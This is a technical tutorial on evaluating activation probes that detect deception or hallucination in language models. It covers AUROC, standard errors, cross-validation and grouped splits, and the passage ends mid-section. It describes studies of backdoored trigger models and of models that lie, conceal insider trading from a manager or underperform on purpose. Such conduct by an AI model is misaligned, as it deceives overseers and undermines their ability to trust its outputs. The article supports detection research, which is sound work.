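# Evaluating hidden-state detectors on small datasets: cross-validation, run-to-run variance and reporting

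## What a hidden-state detector is and how its performance is scored

A hidden-state detector is a classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and outputs a score for some property of the text or of the model's behaviour, such as whether an answer is false or deceptive. The usual kind is a probe, a small classifier (often logistic regression) that researchers train on the activations without changing the language model. Running a probe adds little computation, because the model already computes the activations when it processes the text. Probes may also provide evidence that the output alone does not, since a deceptive answer can look just like an honest one.

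### From text to score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. After each layer, every token position has a vector of numbers, called its activations or hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 entries.

To build a probe, an evaluator runs every labelled text through the model once and saves the vectors at one chosen layer. A text of 50 tokens gives 50 vectors, and the classifier needs one, so the evaluator pools them, most simply by keeping only the last token's vector or by taking the mean over all tokens. Logistic regression then learns one weight for each entry of the pooled vector x, plus an intercept b:

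score = w·x + b, and probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Training adjusts the weights w so that the probability is high for positive examples (such as false or deceptive texts) and low for negative ones. A penalty usually keeps the weights from growing large. A new text goes through the same steps with the weights fixed.

Both the classifier and the pooling rule can vary. In a post on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt, Anthropic didn't use logistic regression. It subtracted the mean vector of one class from the mean vector of the other and scored new prompts by projecting their vectors onto the difference. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six pooling rules on conversations in which a model's reply could have serious consequences. Rules that used all the tokens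 did best, and using only the last token did consistently badly. That ranking may not hold for short factual answers, where the last token comes after everything relevant.

### Two uses, and why the datasets are small

One use of hidden-state detectors is to catch hallucinations, which are fluent statements without factual support. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) fitted a logistic probe to the last token's vector at every layer of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using four datasets of 400 items each. The best layer reached an AUROC (a ranking score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) between 0.904 and 1.000, depending on the model and dataset. The datasets supplied the true and false answers, so the probes learned to distinguish between texts that the models had read. These results don't show whether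 the probes would also detect a model's own hallucinations.

For the other case, deception, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) fitted logistic regression at layer 22 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. Each pair of training texts contained the same true statement, but in one the user had first told the model to pretend to be an honest person, and in the other a dishonest one. The probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 on transcripts in which the model lied in a roleplay, concealed insider trading from its manager or underperformed on purpose.

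Some of the datasets had few usable transcripts. The roleplay set had 371 responses, of which 84 were ambiguous, leaving 84 honest and 203 deceptive. In a follow-up to the insider-trading scenario, the manager asked directly about inside information, and the model kept lying so consistently that only 24 of 656 responses were honest. Having only 24 honest responses limits how much can be learned from such a set, however many deceptive responses it contains.

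In other settings, examples of misbehaviour are scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes with as few as one to ten positive examples to simulate a future in which models rarely misbehave. Labels can also be expensive: *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) used an annotation procedure with web search to mark which tokens belonged to invented names and facts. For deception, more spending may not produce reliable labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that labelling a response as strategic deception requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals, which are hard to establish. For example, a model that lies in a roleplay may only be following instructions. Adding more transcripts of that kind would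 enlarge the dataset without making its labels more trustworthy.

### The example benchmark

The running example is a benchmark with invented data, using round numbers close to published sizes.

The constructed example has 300 texts, 100 positive and 200 negative, with one activation vector of 4,096 entries per text. The evaluator divides the texts into five parts, each with 20 positives and 40 negatives, and runs the whole evaluation five times. The example assumes a true AUROC near 0.85, which in a real study is the unknown value the evaluator is trying to estimate.

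### AUROC as a count of pairs

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of positives that a detector catches (the true positive rate) against the share of negatives that it wrongly flags (the false positive rate), as the threshold for raising an alarm moves from high to low. The area under it equals the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. So it is possible to compute AUROC without drawing any curve:

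AUROC = (pairs in which the positive scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (positives × negatives)

Take three positives with scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three negatives with scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. That makes nine pairs.

| | Negative, 0.6 | Negative, 0.4 | Negative, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive, 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive, 0.4 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The entries add up to 7.5, and 7.5 / 9 = 0.83. If the weakest positive had scored 0.65 instead of 0.4, it would have ranked above all three negatives and the AUROC would have been 1. One example can change the AUROC this much because it is in three of the nine pairs. The example benchmark has 100 × 200 = 20,000 pairs, but they come from only 300 texts, and the precision of the AUROC depends on the number of texts, not the number of pairs.

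### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all six scores in the example leaves AUROC at 0.83, but a detector that raises an alarm above 0.5 would then flag nothing, because the highest score would be 0.45. Anyone who deploys a detector has to choose a threshold, and AUROC does not help with that choice.

The same halving ruins calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among texts to which a calibrated detector gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% are positive. McKenzie and colleagues designed a system that passes uncertain cases to a classifier that needs more compute. Because their probes were imperfectly calibrated, they defined "uncertain" as close to the median score instead of close to 0.5.

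A detector can also have a high AUROC and still fail at low false positive rates. Suppose that three of the 200 negatives in the example benchmark score above every positive, and the other 197 score below every positive. The AUROC is 197/200 = 0.985. A false positive rate of 1% allows only two false alarms, so the threshold must be above the lowest of those three negatives, where the detector catches no positives. Low false positive rates matter because the behaviour being detected tends to be rare. If 100 responses in 100,000 are deceptive, even a false positive rate of 1% produces about 1,000 false alarms.

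Published probes show the same gap. McKenzie and colleagues report a mean AUROC above 0.95 for their chosen probe on development data, but on the test datasets their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate, with the threshold set on ordinary chat responses. When they moved the probe two layers up, that share fell to nearly zero on both insider-trading datasets, although the probe still separated honest from deceptive responses fairly well. In a benchmark with 200 negatives, only two or three texts determine the 1% threshold, so it can hardly measure a rate that low.

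### Training, validation and test data

A detector's score on the examples used to build it overstates how well it will do on new ones, so evaluators divide their data by purpose. They use training data to fit the weights and validation data (also called development data) to choose between options such as the layer, the pooling rule or the strength of the penalty. The test data should be used only to compute the reported score. McKenzie and colleagues chose the pooling rule with the highest mean AUROC on their development sets. Another rule then scored slightly higher on the test sets, and they noted this but kept their choice.

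Splitting 300 texts into training, validation and test sets leaves little in each. Tyagi and Heimersheim did without a validation set in their main experiments, reasoning that someone with a handful of positives cannot spare any. K-fold cross-validation is the common way to avoid reserving data only for testing. The evaluator divides the dataset into K parts, called folds, trains a detector on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until each fold has been used for testing once. In the example benchmark K is 5, so each detector is trained on 240 texts and tested on the other 60. A run is one complete pass over the folds.

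Suppose one run gives fold AUROCs of 0.80, 0.83, 0.85, 0.87 and 0.90. The mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.038. The standard deviation describes how much individual folds differ. To estimate how far the 0.85 would move if someone repeated the study on 300 new texts, a reader needs the standard error. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) likewise distinguishes the dispersion of the data from the precision of the mean. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews*, a tutorial for people who pool medical studies, lists confusing the standard deviation with the standard error among the most common data-entry errors in that work.

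The standard error of the mean of n independent measurements is their standard deviation divided by √n, which here would be 0.038 / √5 = 0.017. But the folds are not independent, because any two of the five detectors share 180 of their 240 training texts, and each text is used for both training and testing. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) showed in *Cross-validation* that this dependence tends to make the interval too narrow when the analogous shortcut is used for error rates. The 0.017 is therefore probably too small.

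### More dimensions than examples

Held-out data matter in all of machine learning, but especially for probes trained on small datasets, where the training score is inflated and carries almost no information about performance on new data.

In the example benchmark, finding weights that give exactly +1 to every positive training text and −1 to every negative one means solving 240 linear equations, one per text, in 4,097 unknowns (4,096 weights and the intercept). If no training vector is a linear combination of the others, these equations have a solution for any set of labels, so the training texts can be separated perfectly whether the labels are real or were assigned by coin toss.

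Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, ran nearly this experiment. The dataset had 48 prompts, half of them on topics politically sensitive in China, and the activations had 4,096 dimensions. A linear classifier reached 100% training accuracy on the real labels, but it also reached 100% on randomly shuffled labels at every layer tested from the third onward. Six-fold cross-validation distinguished the two, with accuracy of about 50% (chance) on the shuffled labels and 73–100% on the real labels across eight models.

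Activations from real text are not in perfectly general position, so a linear classifier can fail to separate the classes. *RAPTOR* (2026) checked six datasets at 28 layers each and found a linear classifier with zero training error for 152 of the 168 dataset-layer pairs.

Adding to w any vector at right angles to all 240 training vectors leaves every training score unchanged. At least 3,856 independent directions meet this condition. A new text will generally have some component along them, so its score does change. The training data therefore don't determine which of the many perfect solutions to use. The penalty on large weights does, by setting the components of w along these directions to zero. The probe then lies in the space spanned by its 240 training vectors, which changes when the training texts change. This is one reason the choice of split can shift the result so noticeably.

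Even a good score on new data needs a baseline. Anthropic tested 1,000 random, untrained directions on one of its trigger-trained models. Most did poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. Anthropic attributes this to the models' activations representing the trigger very prominently, possibly because of how the researchers had built it in. An AUROC of 95% from a trained probe on such a model is therefore weak evidence that the training helped.

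### The trained detector and the training method

Suppose that cross-validation on the example benchmark gives an AUROC of 0.85. That figure combines results from five probes, each fitted to a different set of 240 texts, so it is not the score of any single detector. The evaluator then deploys a sixth probe, fitted to all 300 texts, which has no test score of its own.

Bates and colleagues distinguish the error of the model fitted to the data at hand from the average error of the fitting procedure over many datasets of the same size. Someone about to deploy a detector cares about the error of that detector, while a researcher comparing methods cares about the average error. Cross-validation mainly estimates the average. For ordinary least-squares regression with normally distributed noise, Bates and colleagues proved that, given the input features, the cross-validated estimate is statistically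 independent of the fitted model's true error. The estimate therefore gives no indication of whether this dataset happened to produce an unusually good or bad model. The proof does not cover logistic probes scored by AUROC, though they cite earlier work that found only a weak link between the estimate and the true error more generally.

A single split measures one trained detector directly, but the score is noisy because the test part is small. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, simulated datasets of 150 observations to see whether a specific model's own test score or the average over many random splits came closer to that model's true performance. The average was closer when the test part was small, and the model's own score was closer when the test part was large and the training part small. The same was true for AUROC. A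 cross-validated score can therefore be the better estimate even for a single detector, provided that detectors trained on different splits perform similarly.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe how one trained probe performs on new kinds of transcript, while Frank's cross-validated accuracies describe a training method. The true AUROC of the example benchmark also describes a training method. It is the average AUROC that probes would reach on unlimited new texts if each were fitted to its own fresh sample of 240. Any one of those probes may have an AUROC somewhat above or below 0.85.

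## How precise an AUROC from a few hundred examples can be

The error of a test score is easiest to calculate when an evaluator scores a finished detector once, on examples not used to build it. Suppose such a detector is tested on all 300 texts of the example benchmark and has an AUROC of 0.85.

### The Hanley-McNeil formula

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave radiologists a formula for the standard error of an AUROC:

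SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (N − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (P × N) )

Here A is the AUROC, P the number of positives and N the number of negatives. Q1 is the probability that two random positives both score higher than one random negative. Q2 is the probability that one random positive scores higher than two random negatives.

Many of the 20,000 pairs in the benchmark share a text, so they are not independent. If they were, only the term A(1 − A) would matter, and the standard error would be 0.0025. When a negative has an unusually high score, several positives will probably rank below it, so pairs that share a negative tend to be ranked correctly or incorrectly together. Q1 − A² is the covariance between two such pairs, and Q2 − A² is the covariance between two pairs that share a positive.

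With the individual scores in hand, an evaluator can count Q1 and Q2 directly. Before there are any data, or when a paper reports only the AUROC and the class sizes, they have to come from a model. Hanley and McNeil used one in which the scores of both classes follow exponential distributions:

Q1 = A / (2 − A) and Q2 = 2A² / (1 + A)

At A = 0.85 this gives Q1 = 0.7391 and Q2 = 0.7811, while A² = 0.7225. For the example benchmark,

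SE = √( [0.1275 + 99 × 0.0166 + 199 × 0.0586] / 20,000 ) = 0.026

A 95% interval is constructed so that it would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The simplest version is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 0.80 to 0.90. A single fold of 20 positives and 40 negatives gives a standard error of 0.058 and an interval from 0.74 to 0.96. Two equally good detectors tested on separate samples of this size would differ in measured AUROC by 0.1 or more about a quarter of the time.

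Hanley and McNeil tried the formula on CT images from 109 patients, which one reader had rated from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Counting Q1 and Q2 gave a standard error of 0.032, the exponential model gave 0.031, and a more laborious fit of two normal distributions gave 0.030.

### The smaller class limits precision

Unless the classes are tiny, the formula is close to

SE² ≈ (Q2 − A²) / P + (Q1 − A²) / N

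For the example benchmark, the two parts are 0.0586/100 and 0.0166/200, so the positives account for almost 90% of the squared error. Adding negatives reduces only the second part.

| Positives | Negatives | Standard error at AUROC 0.85 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.028 | ± 0.054 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.026 | ± 0.051 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.025 | ± 0.048 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.024 | ± 0.047 |
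| 150 | 150 | 0.022 | ± 0.044 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.019 | ± 0.038 |

Labelling 800 more negatives would barely change the error. Labelling 100 more positives would cut it by a quarter.

The exponential model exaggerates how much it matters which class is smaller. It gives a standard error of 0.026 for 100 positives and 200 negatives but 0.021 for 200 positives and 100 negatives, even though swapping the labels and reversing the sign of every score leaves AUROC unchanged. Shu and Zou (2022), in *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies*, derived a variance from normal distributions instead. If the scores of both classes are equally spread out, their formula gives about 0.023 whichever class has the 100 examples. A cautious evaluator can compute the Hanley-McNeil error with each class in turn as the positive one and keep the larger value.

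A dataset with many examples can therefore still give an imprecise AUROC if one class is small. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect wrong answers to medical questions. On one of their datasets, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave 4,992 usable answers, of which only 89 were hallucinated. At an AUROC of 0.85, the Hanley-McNeil error for that set would be 0.026, the same as for the 300 texts of the example benchmark.

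### How many examples a narrower interval needs

A 95% interval of plus or minus 0.02 requires a standard error of 0.0102. At an AUROC of 0.85 and two negatives per positive, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives a required sample of about 643 positives and 1,286 negatives, or roughly 1,900 texts. The normal model with equal spreads gives about 1,560, still five times the size of the benchmark. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples, because it shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

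Few detector studies have that much data, but Vankadaru and colleagues had about 21,000 answers per model after combining their four datasets. Their 95% intervals, computed by resampling the data, were roughly plus or minus 0.006. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives the same width for one of their models, BioMistral-7B, which had an AUROC of 0.81.

An evaluator may care less about the width of the interval than about its lower end. Shu and Zou's sample-size formula starts from a required lower limit and the probability of achieving it, which they call the assurance:

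n = [(z + 1.96) / (logit θ − logit θ₀)]² × f / [θ²(1 − θ)²] × π/3

In this formula, n is the total number of examples, θ is the expected AUROC, θ₀ is the value that the whole interval should lie above, and f is n times the variance of the AUROC. The logit of x is log(x / (1 − x)), and z is 0 for an assurance of 50% and 0.84 for 80%. The factor π/3 accounts for the small loss of efficiency in an analysis that does not assume normal scores.

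Suppose the evaluator of the example benchmark wants to claim an AUROC above 0.80. If the true AUROC θ is 0.85, the threshold θ₀ is 0.80 and the spreads are equal, then f is 0.155. The formula gives 317 texts for an assurance of 50% and 647 for 80%. With 300 texts, the interval therefore has slightly less than a 50% chance of lying entirely above 0.80.

### Estimating the error from the scores

Once the test scores exist, the AUROC's standard error can be estimated from them without assuming a distribution. The usual method is the one DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published in 1988, which is the default in Stata's *roctab* command for ROC analysis. For each positive, it computes the share of negatives that score lower, and for each negative, the share of positives that score higher, counting ties as half. The squared standard error is the variance of the positives' shares divided by the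 number of positives, plus the variance of the negatives' shares divided by the number of negatives.

The six scores from the earlier AUROC calculation illustrate DeLong's method. The positives (0.9, 0.7 and 0.4) have shares of 1, 1 and 0.5, with a variance of 0.083. The negatives (0.6, 0.4 and 0.1) have shares of 0.67, 0.83 and 1, with a variance of 0.028. The AUROC is 0.83, with a standard error of √(0.083/3 + 0.028/3) = 0.19. Unlike the exponential model, DeLong's method gives the same standard error whichever class the evaluator calls positive.

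The bootstrap estimates the standard error by simulation instead of algebra. In the stratified version, the evaluator draws 100 positives at random with replacement from the benchmark's 100, and 200 negatives from its 200 in the same way, so some texts appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator then computes the AUROC of the new sample and repeats the process at least a thousand times. The standard deviation of these AUROCs estimates the standard error, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles form a 95% interval. Stratifying keeps the class sizes fixed, which matters when positives are few, because an unstratified draw could by chance contain hardly any. The bootstrap takes longer than DeLong's method, but it also works for measures whose standard error has no convenient formula, such as the share of positives caught at a fixed false positive rate.

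Neither method retrains the detector, so the standard error leaves out the variation from using a different training set or training seed. It also needs adjusting when the scores come from overlapping cross-validation folds.

### A validation set with 17 honest dialogues

In a 2026 replication on a real deception dataset, a probe's AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random seed. An independent researcher took the transcripts that Apollo Research had released with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' study and ran them through five open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. The researcher trained the probe on one part of the roleplay set (84 honest and 203 deceptive dialogues) and tested it on the rest, which contained only about 17 honest dialogues.

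If that part was a fifth of the data, it also contained about 41 deceptive dialogues. At an AUROC of 0.93, the Hanley-McNeil standard error is 0.033 with the deceptive dialogues as positives and 0.045 with the honest ones as positives. The observed range of 0.09 is 2.8 times the smaller standard error. Seven or eight independent draws from a normal distribution span about 2.8 standard deviations on average, so the choice of validation dialogues could account for the whole range. Each new split also changed the training data, which probably added some variation.

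The researcher switched to five-fold cross-validation before computing any results on transfer between datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this gave an AUROC of 0.9365, which was 0.0035 below the minimum of 0.94 that the researcher had set beforehand. Even with all 287 dialogues used as test data, and ignoring the dependence between folds, the standard error is at least 0.014, or four times the shortfall. Fixing the threshold in advance was sensible, but a dataset with only 84 honest dialogues is too small to show whether the true AUROC is above or below 0.94.

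### Where the intervals fail

For the seed with the highest AUROC in the replication, 0.97, the Hanley-McNeil error is 0.020 and the simple interval runs from 0.93 to 1.01, although an AUROC cannot exceed 1. The interval is symmetric, but Hanley and McNeil found in simulations that AUROC estimates have a longer tail towards 0.5, especially when the true AUROC is near 1.

Their rule of thumb treats the test as m independent pairs, where m = A(1 − A) / SE². The symmetric interval becomes unreliable when the expected number of wrongly ranked pairs, m(1 − A), falls below 5. This number is 28 for the full example benchmark, but for a split with 17 honest dialogues it is about 4 at an AUROC of 0.93 and 2 at 0.97.

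The common remedy is to build the interval on the logit scale, where the standard error is SE / [A(1 − A)], and convert its endpoints back to the AUROC scale. The AUROC of 0.97 then has an interval from 0.89 to 0.99. In the example benchmark, the interval changes only slightly, from 0.80–0.90 to 0.79–0.89.

This version did better in simulations of small samples. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, compared ten intervals on samples of 40, 100 and 200, with true AUROCs around 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With 40 examples and an AUROC of 0.9, the usual symmetric interval contained the true value only 89% of the time. The logit interval's coverage stayed between about 95% and 96% across the sample sizes. Its coverage was still close to 95% with two negatives per positive, but slightly too low with nine. Shu and Zou, who combined DeLong's standard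 error with the logit scale, found coverage close to 95% with as few as 63 examples.

The two studies disagree about whether the logit interval's coverage drops when one class has more widely spread scores than the other. In Kottas and colleagues' simulations, its median coverage fell to 89% when the positives had half the variance of the negatives. Shu and Zou saw no such drop, even when the standard deviation of one class was twice that of the other. The logit interval is still the best default of those they tested, but a nominal 95% interval may cover the true AUROC less than 95% of the time when the spreads are very unequal.

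Kottas and colleagues also give a shortcut formula for the standard error, √(A(1 − A) / (0.75n − 1)), which uses only the AUROC A and the total number of examples n. It gives 0.024 for the example benchmark. The formula assumes classes of similar size. With nine negatives per positive, intervals based on it contained the true AUROC less than 80% of the time.

An interval based on very few positives can be valid, but it will be wide. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), a study of credit scores, describes earlier work by Engelmann and colleagues, who drew small samples from a huge set of borrowers. Even with ten defaulters, the normal and bootstrap intervals were similar and contained the value from the full dataset. At an AUROC of 0.85, however, ten positives give a Hanley-McNeil standard error of at least 0.077 however many negatives there are, or an interval of about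 plus or minus 0.15.

When every positive in the test set outscores every negative, the AUROC is 1 and none of the main methods gives a usable confidence interval. Every bootstrap sample also has an AUROC of 1, so the bootstrap interval runs from 1 to 1. The Hanley-McNeil and DeLong standard errors are both zero, and the logit of 1 is infinite. This can easily happen in practice. Aiersilan's hallucination probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 in one case.

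A detector can be imperfect even when the interval around its measured AUROC of 1 has zero width. Suppose a detector separates 20 positives from 40 negatives without error, but would rank 14% of all positives below every negative. A random sample of 20 positives would include none of that 14% about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score on this test is compatible with a true AUROC of about 0.86. This is a worst case, since a detector rarely ranks the positives it misses below every negative, but 0.86 is a more reasonable lower limit than 1.

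### Too few examples to test, too few to train

When the same scarce positives are also needed to train the detector, the detector itself may be worse too. A larger test set would give a more precise estimate of its lower AUROC but would not raise the AUROC itself.

Tyagi and Heimersheim separated the two problems by scoring every probe on a separate test set with equal numbers of both classes, however few positives it had been trained on. The probes were trained to detect either spam emails or dishonest answers in MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict its beliefs. They compared balanced training sets with sets containing all available negatives, 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty, and repeated the training with ten random seeds.

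With one to ten positives, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best kinds of probe by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains shrank to 0.000 and 0.007. Extra negatives can thus partly make up for a shortage of positives in training, but in a test set they soon stop making the AUROC estimate more precise. The benefit did not clearly extend to text-message spam, where the probes trained on one to ten positives gained 0.012 in AUROC but caught slightly fewer positives at a 1% false positive rate.

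Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional spam emails. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling it with real emails, but increasing it tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse. Some of the generated emails were very similar to each other, which is a further reason not to add them to a test set. The standard error is calculated as if the examples were independent, so near-copies would make it too small.

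Their experiment was possible because both datasets had extra positives for testing. Someone with only ten positives would face an error of about 0.077 at an AUROC of 0.85 even if all ten were used for testing, and that error is larger than the reported gains. That person could follow the training advice but would have little chance of confirming that it worked.

The number of training examples a probe needs depends heavily on the property it detects. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 generated conversations and scored them on fixed test sets with 6,462 conversations in total. The probes were meant to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, or replies that followed the user's instruction. Cutting the training set from 590 to 80 conversations lowered AUROC by a few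 hundredths for the first two kinds of probe on Gemma-3-27B-IT, but by up to 0.21 for the instruction probes.

Checkervarty attributes the difference to how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation generalizes to the others. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation scored 0.98 on the other generated kinds, compared with 0.80 for instruction-following. Instruction-following probes therefore needed examples of nearly every kind.

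In the example benchmark, each cross-validation probe trains on 240 texts. Going by Checkervarty's curves, that would be plenty for high-stakes situations, where doubling the data gained no more than 0.01 beyond 110 to 170 examples, but too few for instruction-following, where none of the curves levelled off before 350. To check which case applies, an evaluator can retrain on half of the training data and compare the two detectors on the same test examples. If the AUROC drops clearly, more training data would probably help. If it hardly changes and the interval is still wide, it is better to add newly labelled examples to the test set, starting with the smaller class.

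## Splitting the data into folds and combining their scores

The standard errors so far apply to a finished detector scored once on independent texts. Cross-validation also requires deciding which texts go into which fold and how to combine the scores of five detectors into one AUROC. Either decision can shift the AUROC by more than the example benchmark's standard error of 0.026.

An evaluator can divide a dataset in five steps:

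1. Find the groups, which are sets of texts that share a source, such as several answers to one question.
2. Assign whole groups to folds, so that no group has members in both the training and the test data.
3. Among the possible assignments, choose one that gives every fold about the same proportion of positives.
4. Count the groups, positives and negatives in each fold, and use fewer folds if any count is too low.
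5. Save the fold number of every text and use the same assignment for every detector.

Keeping each group within one fold matters more than balancing the classes, because splitting a group across folds can bias the AUROC, whereas slightly uneven folds make it a little noisier.

### Finding the groups

Many datasets for hidden-state detectors contain related texts. A researcher may sample ten answers to each question, paraphrase each prompt, write a true and a false version of each statement, or fill different names into one template. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also trained on matched pairs of honest and dishonest texts.

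Which texts must stay in the same fold depends on what will be new when someone uses the detector. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) make this the first decision in an evaluation in *Model validation in machine learning*, a guide aimed mainly at biomedical research. Someone who will apply a model to new patients must test it on patients absent from the training data, however many recordings each patient supplied. By the same reasoning, a detector for new questions needs folds that keep all the answers to a question together. If the detector will only be applied to one fixed list of questions, a random split of the answers is a fair test.

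A text can belong to two groups, for example if it shares a question with one text and a template with another. The evaluator can then merge all texts connected by a shared question or template into one larger group. If every text uses the same template, cross-validation cannot measure how well the detector works on other templates.

Another option is to keep only one text from each group. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used both approaches in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, which studies mathematical reasoning. They kept all attempts at a problem on the same side of the split for a probe that predicts whether a model's reasoning will end in a correct answer, and used one failed attempt per problem for a classifier that distinguishes kinds of failure.

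Dropping texts wastes labels, but perhaps not much information. Baygin and colleagues give an approximation for n texts in groups of m, where ρ is the correlation within a group:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the 300 texts of the example benchmark were ten answers to each of 30 questions, and ρ were 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 55 independent texts. Sampling more answers to the same questions could not raise that number above 60. The formula is rough because real groups differ in size and correlation, but it shows why the number of groups matters as well as the number of texts. A bootstrap should also resample whole groups.

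### Shared questions can raise the score

Language models tend to get a hard question wrong in most samples. Suppose the training data contain nine answers to a question, eight of them wrong. A probe that recognises the question can then predict that a tenth answer, in the test data, is wrong too, without having learned anything about truth.

Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, sampled ten answers to each question and scored the same detectors under two splits. Both splits put three quarters of the eligible data into training, but one assigned whole questions and the other assigned individual answers. Under the answer-level split, a question stays undivided only if all ten of its answers land on the same side, so the expected share of questions with answers on both sides is 1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰, or 94%.

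They tested their own detector, LOTUS, which summarises activations across tokens and nine layers, and two earlier ones. HARP uses only the final layer, and ACT-ViT applies a small transformer to activations from several layers and tokens. These are the mean AUROCs over five runs for two of the four datasets, with answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Dataset | Detector | Whole questions | Individual answers |
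|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | HARP | 0.677 | 0.810 |
| NQ-Open | ACT-ViT | 0.791 | 0.829 |
| NQ-Open | LOTUS | 0.793 | 0.911 |
| TyDiQA-GP | HARP | 0.799 | 0.918 |
| TyDiQA-GP | ACT-ViT | 0.828 | 0.868 |
| TyDiQA-GP | LOTUS | 0.879 | 0.947 |

Dividing questions between the training and test sets raised the AUROC of every detector on every dataset, by between less than 0.01 and 0.133. The gains differ enough that they can change which detector scores higher. On TyDiQA-GP, HARP is 0.03 behind ACT-ViT when questions are kept whole but 0.05 ahead when they are divided. A reader can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, and can't tell that questions were divided from the sizes of the training and test sets, which are nearly the same under both splits.

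The inflated scores often also varied less between runs. For LOTUS on NQ-Open, the standard deviation over the five runs was 0.052 when the split kept questions whole and 0.010 when it divided them. Choosing the split with less variation would therefore have meant choosing the one that inflated the scores.

Even with whole questions in each fold, a detector can learn what hard questions look like. To separate this from the ability to judge answers, Sharma and colleagues also computed a within-question AUROC, which compares correct answers only with wrong answers to the same question. A detector that gives all answers to a question the same score gets 0.5. On TruthfulQA, again with Qwen's answers, HARP fell from 0.775 to 0.678 by this measure and LOTUS from 0.878 to 0.821, while on TyDiQA-GP neither fell. Whether the drop matters depends on how the detector is used. Knowing which questions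 are hard helps someone decide which answers to check by hand, but not which of ten answers to the same question to show a user.

The group kept in one fold can also be larger than a question. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on ScientistQA, which contains several questions about the same person. On questions where Llama knew the relevant facts, a probe modelled on Aiersilan's had an AUROC of 0.904 under a random split. When all questions about a person were in the same fold, its AUROC was 0.765 in their table and 0.730 in their text. Their own detector, which removes influential keywords from the question and measures how the model's preference between two answers changes, fell only from 0.917 to 0.908. Grouping by person therefore widened the gap between the two detectors from 0.013 to at least 0.143.

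The comparison is imperfect because the grouped scores come from five-fold cross-validation and the random ones from separate hold-out sets (single portions of the data set aside for testing). That difference alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.14, since the keyword detector's score barely changed between the same two methods.

Grouping doesn't always change the result much. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), keeping all variants of a problem in one fold changed the AUROC of probes for detecting corrupted reasoning by at most 0.003 across five models. For Qwen2.5-3B, the scores with and without grouping were 0.995 and 0.996 in some order. Scores this close to 1 leave little room for inflation. Recognising a problem also wouldn't help a probe if each problem appeared equally often in clean and corrupted versions. A grouped split takes no more computation than a random one, so it is the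 safer default when the evaluator doesn't know whether groups matter.

### Matched pairs can push the score below chance

When the members of a group have opposite labels, splitting the group across folds lowers the score instead. Suppose a dataset has 150 statements, each in a true and a false version, and an evaluator splits the 300 texts into five balanced folds without regard to the pairs. For about 80% of the test texts, the other version is in the training data with the opposite label. A detector that copied the label of the most similar training text would get all of these wrong and about half of the rest right by chance, for an accuracy of about 10%.

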